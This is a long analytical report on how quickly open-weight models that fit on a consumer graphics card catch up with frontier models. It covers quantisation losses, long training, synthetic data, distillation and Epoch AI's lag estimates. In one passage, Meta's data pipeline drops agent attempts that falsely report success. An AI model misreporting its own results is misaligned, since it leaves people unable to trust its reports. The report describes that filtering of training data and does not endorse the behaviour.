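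According to Migdał, the 2-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B scored about the same on Terminal-Bench as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If that is right, a 10.7 GB model can match two recent frontier models on this test. But in Qwen's own results, the older Opus 4.6 beat even the full Qwen3.8 27B, so the two comparisons probably used different setups.

The 1-bit failure shows that some measures of compression can make a model look more usable than it is. Unsloth, which made the file, reported that it gives the same most likely next token as the full model about 72% of the time. At that rate, the two models disagree more than a thousand times in an answer of several thousand tokens, and any of those disagreements could send the argument in the wrong direction.

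### Damage to long reasoning

Short tests understate how much heavy compression harms reasoning models. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) recommends 4-bit weights with 16-bit intermediate results as a lossless setting. But it reports that quantisation causes larger losses on harder tasks and in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Many of the best current models were trained this way.

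*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that in up to 52% of the cases where a quantised model failed, it had reached the correct answer during its reasoning and then abandoned it. Quantisation had its largest effect on the probabilities of tokens such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of thought. These tokens tend to come up where the model is already uncertain, so a small shift in their probabilities can lead the model to reconsider its answer again.

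Migdał similarly found that, on tasks both versions solved, the 2-bit model wrote about a quarter more tokens than the full one. The 1-bit models did worse with more reasoning, often using up the token budget and returning an empty answer. A setting that lets a quantised model stop earlier might prevent some of these failures, but it would not help a model that never finds the answer.

*Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, from PrismML, a company founded by Caltech researchers, shows an even clearer contrast for the earlier Qwen3.6 27B. An ordinary "2-bit" version, which actually uses 2.8 bits per weight, scored 88.9 on MMLU-Redux, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 93.4 for the original model. Scores dropped much further on the mathematics competition AIME 2026, from 93.3 to 57.5, and on programming problems, from 87.8 to 56.4. A user who tried a few factual questions would probably think the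 2-bit version was nearly as good as the original.

In the same tests, storing weights in around 5 bits barely lowered the average over 15 benchmarks, from 85.07 to 84.99. The average for a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 4 31B made with quantisation-aware training fell further, from 84.58 to 83.41. The two models differ too much for a fair comparison of methods, but quantisation-aware training doesn't guarantee a better result at this precision.

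### Muse Glimmer at two sizes

In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30B model distilled from its larger Muse Spark and designed for consumer hardware. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* offers two compressed versions. The 19.7 GB file, for 32 GB cards, lost an average of 0.2% across 15 benchmarks, and the 16.8 GB file, for 24 GB cards, lost 1.0%. Both are nominally about 4-bit, but their sizes imply 5.6 and 4.8 bits per weight.

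Meta tested its own product and reported only the average loss, which was 1% across 15 benchmarks. The average would be the same if one benchmark fell by 15% and the other 14 stayed the same. Meta claims little or no loss on agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools to complete a job in several steps, but published no separate figures for them.

Nvidia (2026) reported results on each test for its own quantised version, which mixes 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit weights. This version scored 1.8 points higher than the original on Terminal-Bench and 0.8 points lower on GPQA Diamond, and fell from 76.25 to 75.56 on a test of reasoning over several long documents. Nvidia warned that the gains may be noise, which presumably applies to the small losses as well. The results are reassuring about long texts, but they are weak evidence about files that fit on a 24 GB card, because this version takes 24.7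 GB, an average of 6.6 bits per weight.

AtomicChat compared ten of its own versions with the original by checking how often both gave the same token the highest probability. Its 16.0 GB file matched the original on 94.6% of tokens in ordinary text in 30 languages and 95.4% in agentic dialogue with tool calls. Its 9.3 GB file matched on 79.7% and 87.9%. Agentic text did better by this measure, but worse at every size when AtomicChat measured how far the whole set of probabilities moved. Such text is more predictable, so the original model usually gives one token a very high probability, and even a small drop in that probability counts heavily in the second measure. Neither method measures how many tasks a compressed model would fail, and neither Nvidia nor AtomicChat tested Meta's own two files.

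### Bonsai 27B and the cost of one bit

PrismML has compressed Qwen3.6 27B much further. Its *Announcing Bonsai 27B* presents a ternary version, in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a scale, and a 1-bit version, which allows only −1 and 1. Each group of 128 weights shares one 16-bit scale, which adds 0.125 bits per weight. The 1-bit version therefore uses 1.125 bits per weight and takes up 3.9 GB, small enough for an iPhone 17 Pro.

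The last column divides the 1-bit model's failures by the original's, treating each score as a percentage of tasks done correctly.

| Skill | Original | Ternary | 1-bit | Failures, 1-bit against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 1.8 times |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 1.6 times |
| Tool calling | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 1.7 times |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 1.6 times |
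| Knowledge | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 | 1.6 times |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 1.5 times |

PrismML describes mathematics and coding as nearly untouched and tool calling as within a few points of the original. The second claim is wrong for the 1-bit version, which lost 14 points in tool calling. The first is also generous. Mathematics lost only 3.6 points because the original made few mistakes there, but failures rose by as large a proportion as in any other skill. Compression to one bit seems to have damaged all these skills to a similar degree, though the damage is harder to see in scores on the easier tests. For someone who wants the model to operate software, the rise in tool-calling failures from one in five to one in three is likely to be a serious problem. PrismML says long coding jobs are not yet a strong point of the ternary version.

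The ternary result is still impressive, if others can reproduce it. The compressed model keeps about 95% of the original's average score at a theoretical 1.71 bits per weight, while the file that Migdał found useless had about 1.8. The two results come from different versions of Qwen and different tests, but the compression method evidently matters a great deal below 3 bits.

An outside test by the hipfire project, which adapts models to AMD graphics cards, gave less favourable results. It compared the ternary and 1-bit versions of Bonsai with a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.6 27B on a small sample of Wikipedia text. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was 7.4 for the 4-bit copy, 16.7 for the ternary version and 17.8 for the 1-bit version. The 1-bit version's probabilities differed from the 4-bit copy's about as much as those of hipfire's own 2-bit version, which is more than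 twice the size, and clearly more than those of an ordinary 3-bit version of 11 GB. PrismML may have preserved the model's ability to solve problems better than its ability to predict encyclopaedia articles. Bonsai would then be more useful than one would expect from hipfire's figures, but also less like the original model.

PrismML compared Bonsai with other compressed models of 27B and 31B parameters. For an owner with limited memory, the natural alternative is a smaller model at 4 bits, as in Dettmers and Zettlemoyer's experiments. The 1-bit version of Bonsai takes up 3.9 GB, enough to hold a 4-bit model of about 6.5B parameters. Until someone compares the two using current models, the old finding that 4 bits is the best use of a fixed amount of memory has not really been overturned.

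### The limit for a trillion parameters

The experiments suggest that models can be shrunk about threefold with little or no loss of quality, and perhaps fivefold if the owner accepts weaker results on difficult work. PrismML reports a 14-fold reduction, but with a considerable loss of quality.

| Version | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | Reported cost | Size with a trillion parameters |
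|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_M | 4.8 | 3.3 times | Too small to measure reliably | 600 GB |
| Migdał's "2-bit" | 3.1 | 5 times | Clear loss on command-line tasks | About 390 GB |
| Ternary Bonsai, as stored | 2.1 | 7.5 times | 4.6 points on average | About 266 GB |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 1.125 | 14 times | 8.9 points on average | About 141 GB |

An RTX 5090 holds about 275 billion bits. The cache and overhead for long texts leave about 204 billion for the weights, or 0.2 bits for each of a trillion parameters. Reaching that from 16 bits per weight would require a reduction of nearly 80 times. Even a weight with only two possible values needs one bit when stored on its own. Methods that encode many weights together can average somewhat less, but at 0.2 bits, five weights would have to share one bit.

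Smaller models could benefit more. At 1.125 bits per weight, the same card could hold about 180 billion parameters, over four times the usual ceiling, so a forecaster should watch for Bonsai-style versions of models around that size. The largest open-weight models still wouldn't fit. GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, would take about 106 GB. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, about 89 times as many as Qwen3.8 27B, and most of that reduction has to come from training a smaller model rather than storing weights in fewer bits.

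## Experiments on training small models from large ones

Cutting Qwen3.8-Max down to the size of Qwen3.8 27B would mean deleting about 99% of its weights. Developers sometimes prune a finished model, which means deleting part of it and retraining the rest, but they rarely delete nearly that much. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2024) measures capability per parameter and finds that compressed models often have less of it than the originals. So when a model small enough to run on one consumer card catches up with a much larger one, it is usually a new model built at that size from the start.

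A developer can improve a model of fixed size by training it on much more text, by finding or writing better text, and by distillation, which trains it to imitate a larger model. Most current small models were probably trained with all three methods, so we can't tell from their scores how much each contributed. Measuring each method's effect requires experiments that change one thing at a time.

### Training on more text

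The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by its training tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between the two is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio suits a developer who wants the best model for a given amount of training computation, whatever its size. The owner of a gaming card, for whom size matters a great deal, would prefer a smaller model trained for much longer.

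We can estimate how far this goes. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted DeepMind's formula to the same experiments and got

loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

with N and D again standing for parameters and training tokens. No model can remove the 1.82. The next term is the penalty for being small, and the last is the penalty for having seen too little text. Extra text reduces only the last one. Here is what the formula gives for a 27B model:

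| Training tokens per parameter | Training cost | Size of a model with the same loss at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 27B |
| 200 | 10 times | 67B |
| 550 | 27.5 times | 87B |
| 2,000 | 100 times | 110B |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | about 170B |

The first tenfold increase in training compute makes the model equivalent to a model 2.5 times its size. The next tenfold increase adds much less, and no amount of text makes it equivalent to a model larger than about 170B parameters. The formula describes dense models of up to 16 billion parameters and the text that DeepMind used in 2022, so the exact figures are not very reliable. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters is also easier to match than a dense model of that size. Still, long training alone seems unlikely to close a 20-fold or 90-fold gap in size.

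Meta trained models on well over 20 tokens per parameter in the experiments it used to choose a design for the 30B Muse Glimmer. The technical report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) compares a dense design with two mixture-of-experts designs that would take up the same memory on a 32 GB card. Mixture-of-experts models need less computation per token, so Meta could train them on far more text within its budget. The dense design got 550 tokens per parameter, and the other two got 2,800 and 6,000. The dense design still used training computation 2 to 2.5 times as efficiently, and Meta chose it. If Meta also trained the final model on 550 tokens per parameter, it used about 16 trillion tokens.

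### Finding and writing better text

The formula ignores the quality of training text, which also affects performance. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) showed this with models of only 350 million parameters, tested on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. A model trained on ordinary public code solved 20 exercises and had stopped improving. One trained on a filtered selection of that code solved 29, with fewer than half as many training steps. Adding programming textbooks written by another language model raised the total to 33.

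The improvement from 20 to 29 is impressive because the second model was trained on less text. The four extra exercises from the synthetic textbooks could be partly luck. Text written to resemble textbook exercises may also help more on a test of such exercises than on real programming. The approach still spread, and Microsoft later trained its 14B model Phi-4 largely on synthetic text.

Synthetic data is now especially useful for agentic work, because few recordings exist of someone handling a week of email, and the people in them might object to their use. Meta's pipeline for Muse Glimmer first generates a fictional person with an age, a region, an occupation and a network of 10 to 14 contacts. It then fills a mock computer with weeks of that person's messages, calendar entries and documents. A model generates tasks that can be done with those files and contacts, and another step writes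 a checklist for judging the results. An agent attempts the tasks, and Meta discards attempts that fail or falsely report success. Even in successful attempts, Meta doesn't train on steps it considers bad, such as a faulty tool call.

Muse Spark, Muse Glimmer's teacher model, generated at least some of these transcripts. Training on synthetic data is therefore often a form of distillation, and a developer with a better large model can make better synthetic data.

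### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In ordinary training, the developer compares those probabilities with the one token that actually follows in the text. Distillation on output probabilities compares them with the teacher's instead. A common loss is

loss = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is zero when the two models agree exactly.

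Suppose the text so far is "She poured herself a cup of", and the vocabulary has only three tokens:

| Next token | Teacher (p) | Student (q) | p × ln(p / q) | Push from the teacher | Push from a text that says "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.243 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| coffee | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.086 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| milk | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.069 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The loss is 0.088. The last two columns show how strongly each kind of training pushes the student's score for a token up or down. Training on a text that contains "coffee" makes the student less likely to write "tea", although "tea" is the more common continuation. Other texts correct this over time. If 60% of them contain "tea", 30% "coffee" and 10% "milk", their pushes average out to exactly the teacher's column. With the teacher, the student learns from one example what would otherwise take many texts, but it learns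 the teacher's errors just as efficiently.

Muse Glimmer's vocabulary has 202,048 tokens, and saving a score for each of them at every position in trillions of tokens of text would take an impractical amount of storage. Meta saved only the 256 highest scores at each position. It did this while training the teacher, Muse Spark, so it presumably didn't need to run the teacher over the text a second time. Because leaving out the other scores slightly distorts the probabilities, Meta used the KL loss for the first 95% of pre-training (the long first phase, on general text) and ordinary training for the last 5%.

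### Learning from a teacher's answers

Distillation on generated answers is simpler. The teacher answers many questions, and the developer throws out the bad answers and trains the student on the rest as if they were ordinary text. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's probabilities, and the two models don't need to share a vocabulary.

The best-known test comes from DeepSeek, which released the 671-billion-parameter reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek made smaller reasoning models by training existing Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. The largest of these has 32 billion parameters and fits on a 24 GB card at 4 bits per parameter.

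In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek also tested whether the small model needed to learn from R1. It applied reinforcement learning directly to the same 32B base model for more than 10,000 steps, using mathematics, programming and science problems.

| Test | Reinforcement learning on the 32B model | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), single attempts | 47.0 | 72.6 |
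| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning on every test, by a wide margin on the harder mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning did bring the 32B model level with QwQ-32B-Preview, Qwen's own reasoning model at the time. But the small model seems to have been much worse at discovering good ways of reasoning than at copying them from a larger model.

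The distilled model had a cost advantage in this comparison because it benefited from everything DeepSeek had spent on R1. This doesn't change the lag much, since someone has already paid for the teacher by the time a developer trains the student, but relying on a teacher affects how far distillation can go. DeepSeek called distillation economical and effective, but thought further advances might still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

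### Learning from the student's own attempts

A student model trained only on its teacher's answers rarely encounters the kinds of mistakes it will make on its own. One wrong step in a calculation can leave it in a position that appeared in none of those answers. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the attempts and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at every token, so the training covers the student's actual mistakes and how to recover from them.

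Comparing each token with the teacher also gives much more information than the usual reinforcement learning, which gives each attempt a single reward at the end. An attempt of 5,000 tokens yields 5,000 comparisons.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. Both runs started from the same 8B model, which Qwen had already distilled on a teacher's outputs.

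| | Starting model | With reinforcement learning | With on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 86.9 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the computing time, though that figure again can't include the time spent training the teacher. It scored 7 to 10 points higher on the two AIME exams and on programming, but only about 1 to 2 points higher on general knowledge and science.

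Qwen also measured the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this share unchanged, at 90.0% and 83.3% on the two exams, while on-policy distillation raised it to 93.3% and 86.7%. Qwen took this as a sign of the value of a stronger teacher. It might also mean that distillation teaches the student to solve new problems, while reinforcement learning only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. But the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on cost, because each exam has 30 problems and the increase is only one problem per exam.

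Developers can combine distillation with reinforcement learning. Meta found that, for a model of Muse Glimmer's size, adding a stage of on-policy distillation before reinforcement learning consistently gave better results than reinforcement learning alone.

The amount of data can be quite small. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) describes experiments with a 30B Qwen3 model as the teacher and a 4B one as the student. The student first trained on 20,000 of the teacher's solutions, with a loss that combined KL divergence and ordinary training. It then made four attempts at each of 50,000 new problems. At this stage the loss was the reverse KL divergence, which swaps p and q:

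loss = Σ q × ln(q / p)

In the cup of tea example, this gives 0.092 instead of 0.088. The two versions differ more when the models disagree badly. The first heavily penalises a student that gives almost no probability to something the teacher would write. The reversed version heavily penalises a student that often writes something the teacher would almost never write, which makes sense when the student generates the text.

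### When a stronger teacher stops helping

The best available teacher is not always the best choice, according to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), the most careful study of the question. Busbridge and colleagues at Apple trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, using distillation on output probabilities. They then fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss from its size, its number of training tokens and the teacher's loss.

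If the teacher already exists or will serve several students, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training does with the same computation. This advantage holds up to an amount of computation that rises with the student's size. A developer who would have to train a teacher for only one student usually gets a better result by using all the computation to train the student in the ordinary way. With enough text and computation, ordinary training catches up, so distillation produces a good small model faster but doesn't improve the best result possible at that size.

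A better teacher also helps only up to a point, after which the student gets worse as the teacher improves. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap and attribute it to the difference in how much the two models can learn, not just to their sizes. A very strong teacher's probabilities may reflect distinctions that the student can't represent, so the student uses up its limited capacity imitating them badly.

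The study covers pre-training, so its results may not apply to training on reasoning answers or to on-policy distillation. Its largest models are also less than half the size of the largest that now fit on a gaming card. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that each new frontier model automatically leads to a better 27B model. The developer has to find a teacher, or a version of the teacher's output, that a model of that size can learn from.

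### Muse Glimmer and the Qwen models

Muse Glimmer, which Meta released on 10 August, is the best-documented case from 2026 of a model that fits on one consumer graphics card and had a frontier-class teacher. Meta's technical report calls the teacher "Muse Spark", while Engadget's *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* specifies Muse Spark 1.2. According to Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Muse Spark was available only through Meta's own service when Muse Glimmer was released.

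Meta used the teacher at almost every stage. After pre-training on the saved probabilities, Muse Glimmer trained on synthetic and specialised text, including worked reasoning. Meta then extended the length of text the model could handle from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and added examples of agentic work. It returned to ordinary training for this stage because it considered the teacher's probabilities less reliable on such material. Muse Glimmer then trained on example answers, including transcripts saved from many reinforcement-learning runs of Muse Spark. Meta kept the transcripts with high rewards and preferred those from late in each run, when the teacher was better. The final stages were on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning.

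The results are good but not remarkable. In Meta's model card, Muse Glimmer scores higher than the slightly smaller Qwen3.6 27B on 12 of 22 capability tests and lower on the other 10. It scores much higher on tool calling (75.5 against 62.5 on MCP Atlas) and much lower on computer use (65.9 against 75.6 on OSWorld-Verified). Raschka noted that the independent Artificial Analysis index put it slightly behind Qwen3.6 27B overall. Meta also describes it as generally less capable than Muse Spark, its teacher model.

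Meta presents the model as showing that distillation from a frontier-class teacher can produce a capable small model. It clearly can, but the main text of the report doesn't compare the model with a 30B model trained on the same text without the teacher, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from Muse Spark and how much from the long training and the choice of data. DeepSeek's and Qwen's experiments are older but provide better evidence that distillation works.

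Qwen discloses less about the models that have done best on gaming cards. The claim that Qwen3.8 27B is derived from the Max model comes from *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, not from Alibaba. The article also lists the larger model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Qwen has long experience with distillation, and its *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says the method greatly reduced the cost of building its lightweight models. The report gives results for lightweight models from 2B to 8B. But in the Qwen3 family of 2025, Qwen used distillation only to train dense models of up to 14B and one small mixture-of-experts model. The 32B model went through the full course of reinforcement learning and served as a teacher itself. Qwen3.8 27B is closer in size to that teacher than to most of the distilled models. Qwen very likely used its largest model in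 training Qwen3.8 27B, if only to write synthetic data, but nobody outside Alibaba can say how much it mattered.

### Who publishes the weights

A model that fits on one card counts towards the base rate only if its developer lets people download it, however good training methods become. Few companies have a strong teacher model, make a serious effort on small models and are willing to publish the result, and their policies change. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) recounts that Meta helped to lead the open-weight movement with its Llama models, then turned to closed models after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Muse Glimmer was a partial return to open weights. Meta went further in October 2026 and published the weights of Muse Spark, in a release that PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. By then the company had planned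 a still more powerful model, known internally as Watermelon, and The Indian Express reported in August that it was unclear whether that model would be open.

From January 2025, Alibaba kept its Max models closed while publishing smaller ones such as Qwen3.6 27B. It first opened a Max model in August 2026, shortly after its Chinese competitor Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model. The licence for Qwen3.8-Max requires a separate agreement from companies that earn more than $50 million a year from hosting the model or selling coding assistants built on it. Qwen3.8 27B has no such condition.

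For gaming cards, a developer's decision about whether to publish its small models matters more than its decision about the large ones. RTX 4090 owners still got good models from Alibaba during the nineteen months when its best models were closed, because Alibaba could use those models privately as teachers and publish the students. The large policy changes in 2026 were towards openness, which is mildly encouraging, but they also show how quickly one company can reverse itself. Publishing a small model that ties with a commercial product, as Qwen3.8 27B did with Luna, gives up more potential revenue than publishing the small models of a few years ago did. A developer that sells access to similar models might at some point decide to keep such a model private.

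### Who has access to a teacher

Alibaba and Meta can use their own large models however they like, but a developer without one has to use another company's. Closed services generally return text and at most a few of the teacher's probabilities, and several hide or summarise the reasoning. A developer using them can't apply the method Meta used in pre-training and would find on-policy distillation difficult, but could still technically train a small model on the generated answers. However, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use the output to build competing models.

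In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Anthropic said it was responding with better detection, stricter account checks and measures to make Claude's output less useful for that purpose. These are accusations by a competitor, and the figures come from Anthropic alone.

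If Anthropic's figures are even roughly right, distillation is hard to prevent. DeepSeek's 32B student needed about 800,000 samples, a twentieth of the number Anthropic says the three companies took. Blocking 90% of such traffic would still leave enough for two datasets of that size. Restrictions could reduce the quality of the data more than the quantity, for instance by hiding the reasoning.

American companies also disagree about whether to restrict distillation. Mark Zuckerberg argued publicly for distillation when Meta released Muse Glimmer, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*.

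Large open-weight models avoid this dispute, because anyone with enough hardware can run one and save whatever probabilities they want. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion parameters for the published version, 42 billion of them active. That is far too large for a gaming card but manageable for a well-funded team, although the licence limits commercial use. In August 2026 Kimi K3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 63 for Claude Opus 5. By that measure, a developer cut off from every closed model would have had only a slightly weaker teacher, and if Apple's results carry over to larger models, a 27B student might not have benefited from the stronger one anyway.

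## Studies that measure the lag as a trend

Developers combine compression, long training and distillation, so a forecaster mostly needs to know their combined effect, meaning how far small models' scores trail those of frontier models and whether that gap is shrinking. Several groups have estimated similar quantities by fitting trends to many models at once. Only one of these estimates is about gaming cards. Epoch AI published it in August 2025 and put the lag at 6 to 12 months.

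### The trend for gaming cards

Epoch AI compared closed frontier models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, with open-weight models small enough to run on the best Nvidia gaming card of their time. It found the small models through Artificial Analysis and the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that ended in February 2025. For scores, Epoch AI preferred Artificial Analysis' test results, then its own, then developers' figures, which tend to be slightly higher.

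The study used four measures, which were GPQA Diamond, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, MMLU-Pro and LM Arena. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions from many subjects. On the LM Arena website, people see two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. A rating system like the one used in chess turns the votes into Elo scores.

For each measure, Epoch AI took the models that had the best score in their group when they came out, and fitted a straight line to each group:

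score = intercept + slope × release date

The line for small models runs to the right of the frontier line, because small models reach each score later. The lag is the average horizontal distance between the two lines, in months.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

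The measures behind the three short lags overlap a good deal, because the index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. LM Arena is the only measure based on user preferences, and it gives the longest lag by five months. Style can sway voters, but Epoch AI used scores that correct for this, so I would not dismiss the longer lag as an outlier.

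 That leaves a real disagreement between the measures about whether small models catch up within a year.

Epoch AI used a bootstrap to estimate how certain the trends were. It drew 500 new samples from its list of models, with some models repeated and others missing each time, and refitted the lines. The middle 90% of the resulting slopes gives a confidence interval for how fast scores rise. The published average lags have no confidence interval.

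The study leaves out models that need offloading and some important small models that had no usable scores, which makes the lag look longer. Developers also tune small models for well-known tests, which makes the lag look shorter. The shape of the trend matters less, since an S-shaped curve suits percentage scores better than a straight line but gave very similar results.

The change of card in January 2025 also contributed by raising the size limit from 28B to 40B parameters, which admitted a group of strong 32B models. In the study's data, the best GPQA Diamond score is 74 under the new limit and 68.9 under the old one. Small models were gaining about 32 points a year, measured from the first record to the last, so the larger card added about two months of progress. No new card is in sight, so another such gain may not come soon.

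Epoch AI does not seem to have updated the study. Its list of work on open models, *Open-weight models*, runs to October 2026 and has no later estimate for consumer cards. Neither do the newest items in its *Our latest work*, which run to 3 December. The averages therefore predate every model released in the past sixteen months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a rough check. In data from May 2026, Epoch AI gave 144.9 to Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted form of a 35B model released in February 2026. The frontier had reached about that level eleven months before that release with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Epoch AI later scored at 144.6. But the interval for the Qwen model runs from 141 to 151, so the lag could be anywhere from under seven months to more than fourteen. The result is compatible with the 2025 study but far too imprecise to confirm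 it.

### From an average lag to a base rate

An average lag of 7.4 months doesn't establish that small models nearly always match the frontier within a year. If five frontier models were matched after 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9 months, the average lag is 7.4 months and all five were matched within a year. If they were matched after 2, 3, 4, 13 and 15 months, the average is the same, but only three of the five were matched within a year, a base rate of 60%.

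An average lag of 7.4 months means that at least 38% of the lags are shorter than a year, because if more than 62% were 12 months or longer, those alone would push the average above 7.4. An average of 12.4 months, as on LM Arena, is even less informative. The base rate could be 80%, if four lags were 11 months and one was 18, or zero, if all five were 12.4 months.

Even these examples are too generous, because they treat the published figure as an average over frontier models. The figure is an average distance between fitted lines, and actual models score above and below those lines. At 32 points a year, models that run on one consumer card take almost four months longer than the lines suggest to match a frontier model that scores 10 points above its trend on GPQA Diamond. The models that people most want to forecast are often above the trend.

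The trend lines also don't show the censored cases. When the data ended in August 2025, no small model had scored above 74 on GPQA Diamond, while the frontier had reached 87, so no small model had yet matched the frontier models between those scores. Extending a straight line into that range assumes that small models will keep improving at the same rate, which is what a forecaster is trying to find out.

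A further difficulty arises when the two lines have different slopes. On LM Arena, Epoch AI found that small models gained 125 points a year and frontier models 80. In August 2025 GPT-5 had 1,461 points and the best small model in the data had 1,382, a gap of 79. By the usual Elo formula, users would prefer GPT-5 about 61% of the time. We can turn the gap into months in two ways:

79 ÷ 80 × 12 = 11.9 months

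79 ÷ 125 × 12 = 7.6 months

The upper figure is how much earlier the frontier was at the level the small model had reached in August 2025. The lower figure is how long small models would need to reach GPT-5's score. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of open-weight models of any size, calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. Only the backward-looking gap can be measured today, but whether small models will catch up by a deadline depends on the forward-looking one.

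If both trends continued, small models would overtake the frontier in 2027. They couldn't stay ahead of it, because a small model with the best score would itself be the frontier. The trends must therefore stop converging at some point, but the data don't show when.

### Capability density

A different approach is to measure how much capability developers get out of each parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, did this for 29 open-weight models, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2025. Their measure, capability density, compares a model with a standard series of reference models:

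density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ actual parameters

A 4B model with a density of 3 performs as well as a 12B reference model.

Nobody trained a reference model of every size, so the study estimates the missing ones in two steps. Xiao and colleagues trained six models with 5 million to 830 million parameters on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula for the loss:

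loss = a / N^α + b / D^β

N is again the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The loss here covers only the answers to test questions, including step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4o wrote for them.

Models this small score close to chance on real tests, so Xiao and colleagues used better-trained models of up to 4B parameters to fit an S-shaped curve relating loss to score. The curve was a good predictor of the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters. To find a model's density, they worked backwards from its score to a loss and from that loss to a size, assuming the reference model was trained on a trillion tokens.

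The scores came from five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Llama-1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, from 2024, reached about 3. Xiao and colleagues fitted a line to the highest densities over time:

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

With t in days, A is about 0.007, so the highest density doubles roughly every 3.3 months. After that time, a model half the size of today's best should be able to match it. One example in the paper is MiniCPM-1-2.4B, which was released four months after Mistral-7B and performed about as well with 35% of the parameters.

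Shrinking a trillion-parameter model to 30B for a gaming card means dividing its size by 33, or halving it about five times. At 3.3 months per halving, the predicted lag is nearly 17 months, but Epoch AI found average lags of 6 to 12 months. Density growth would shrink the model only to about 210B in 7.4 months and about 74B in 12.4 months. GPT-4's lag was also shorter than predicted. Its size in Epoch AI's data is 1.8 trillion parameters, which implies 20 months to reach 27B, but Gemma 2 27B passed GPT-4's LM Arena score after 12 months.

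Part of the mismatch arises because the trend follows the densest models, which are usually small, while the lag is measured from a frontier model, which may be less dense. Xiao and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-405B was among the best open-weight models but not among the densest, because fully optimising the training of a very large model is too expensive. If a frontier model has a quarter of the density of the best small models, it needs three halvings instead of five, and the predicted lag falls to about 10 months. Mixture-of-experts designs have a similar effect.

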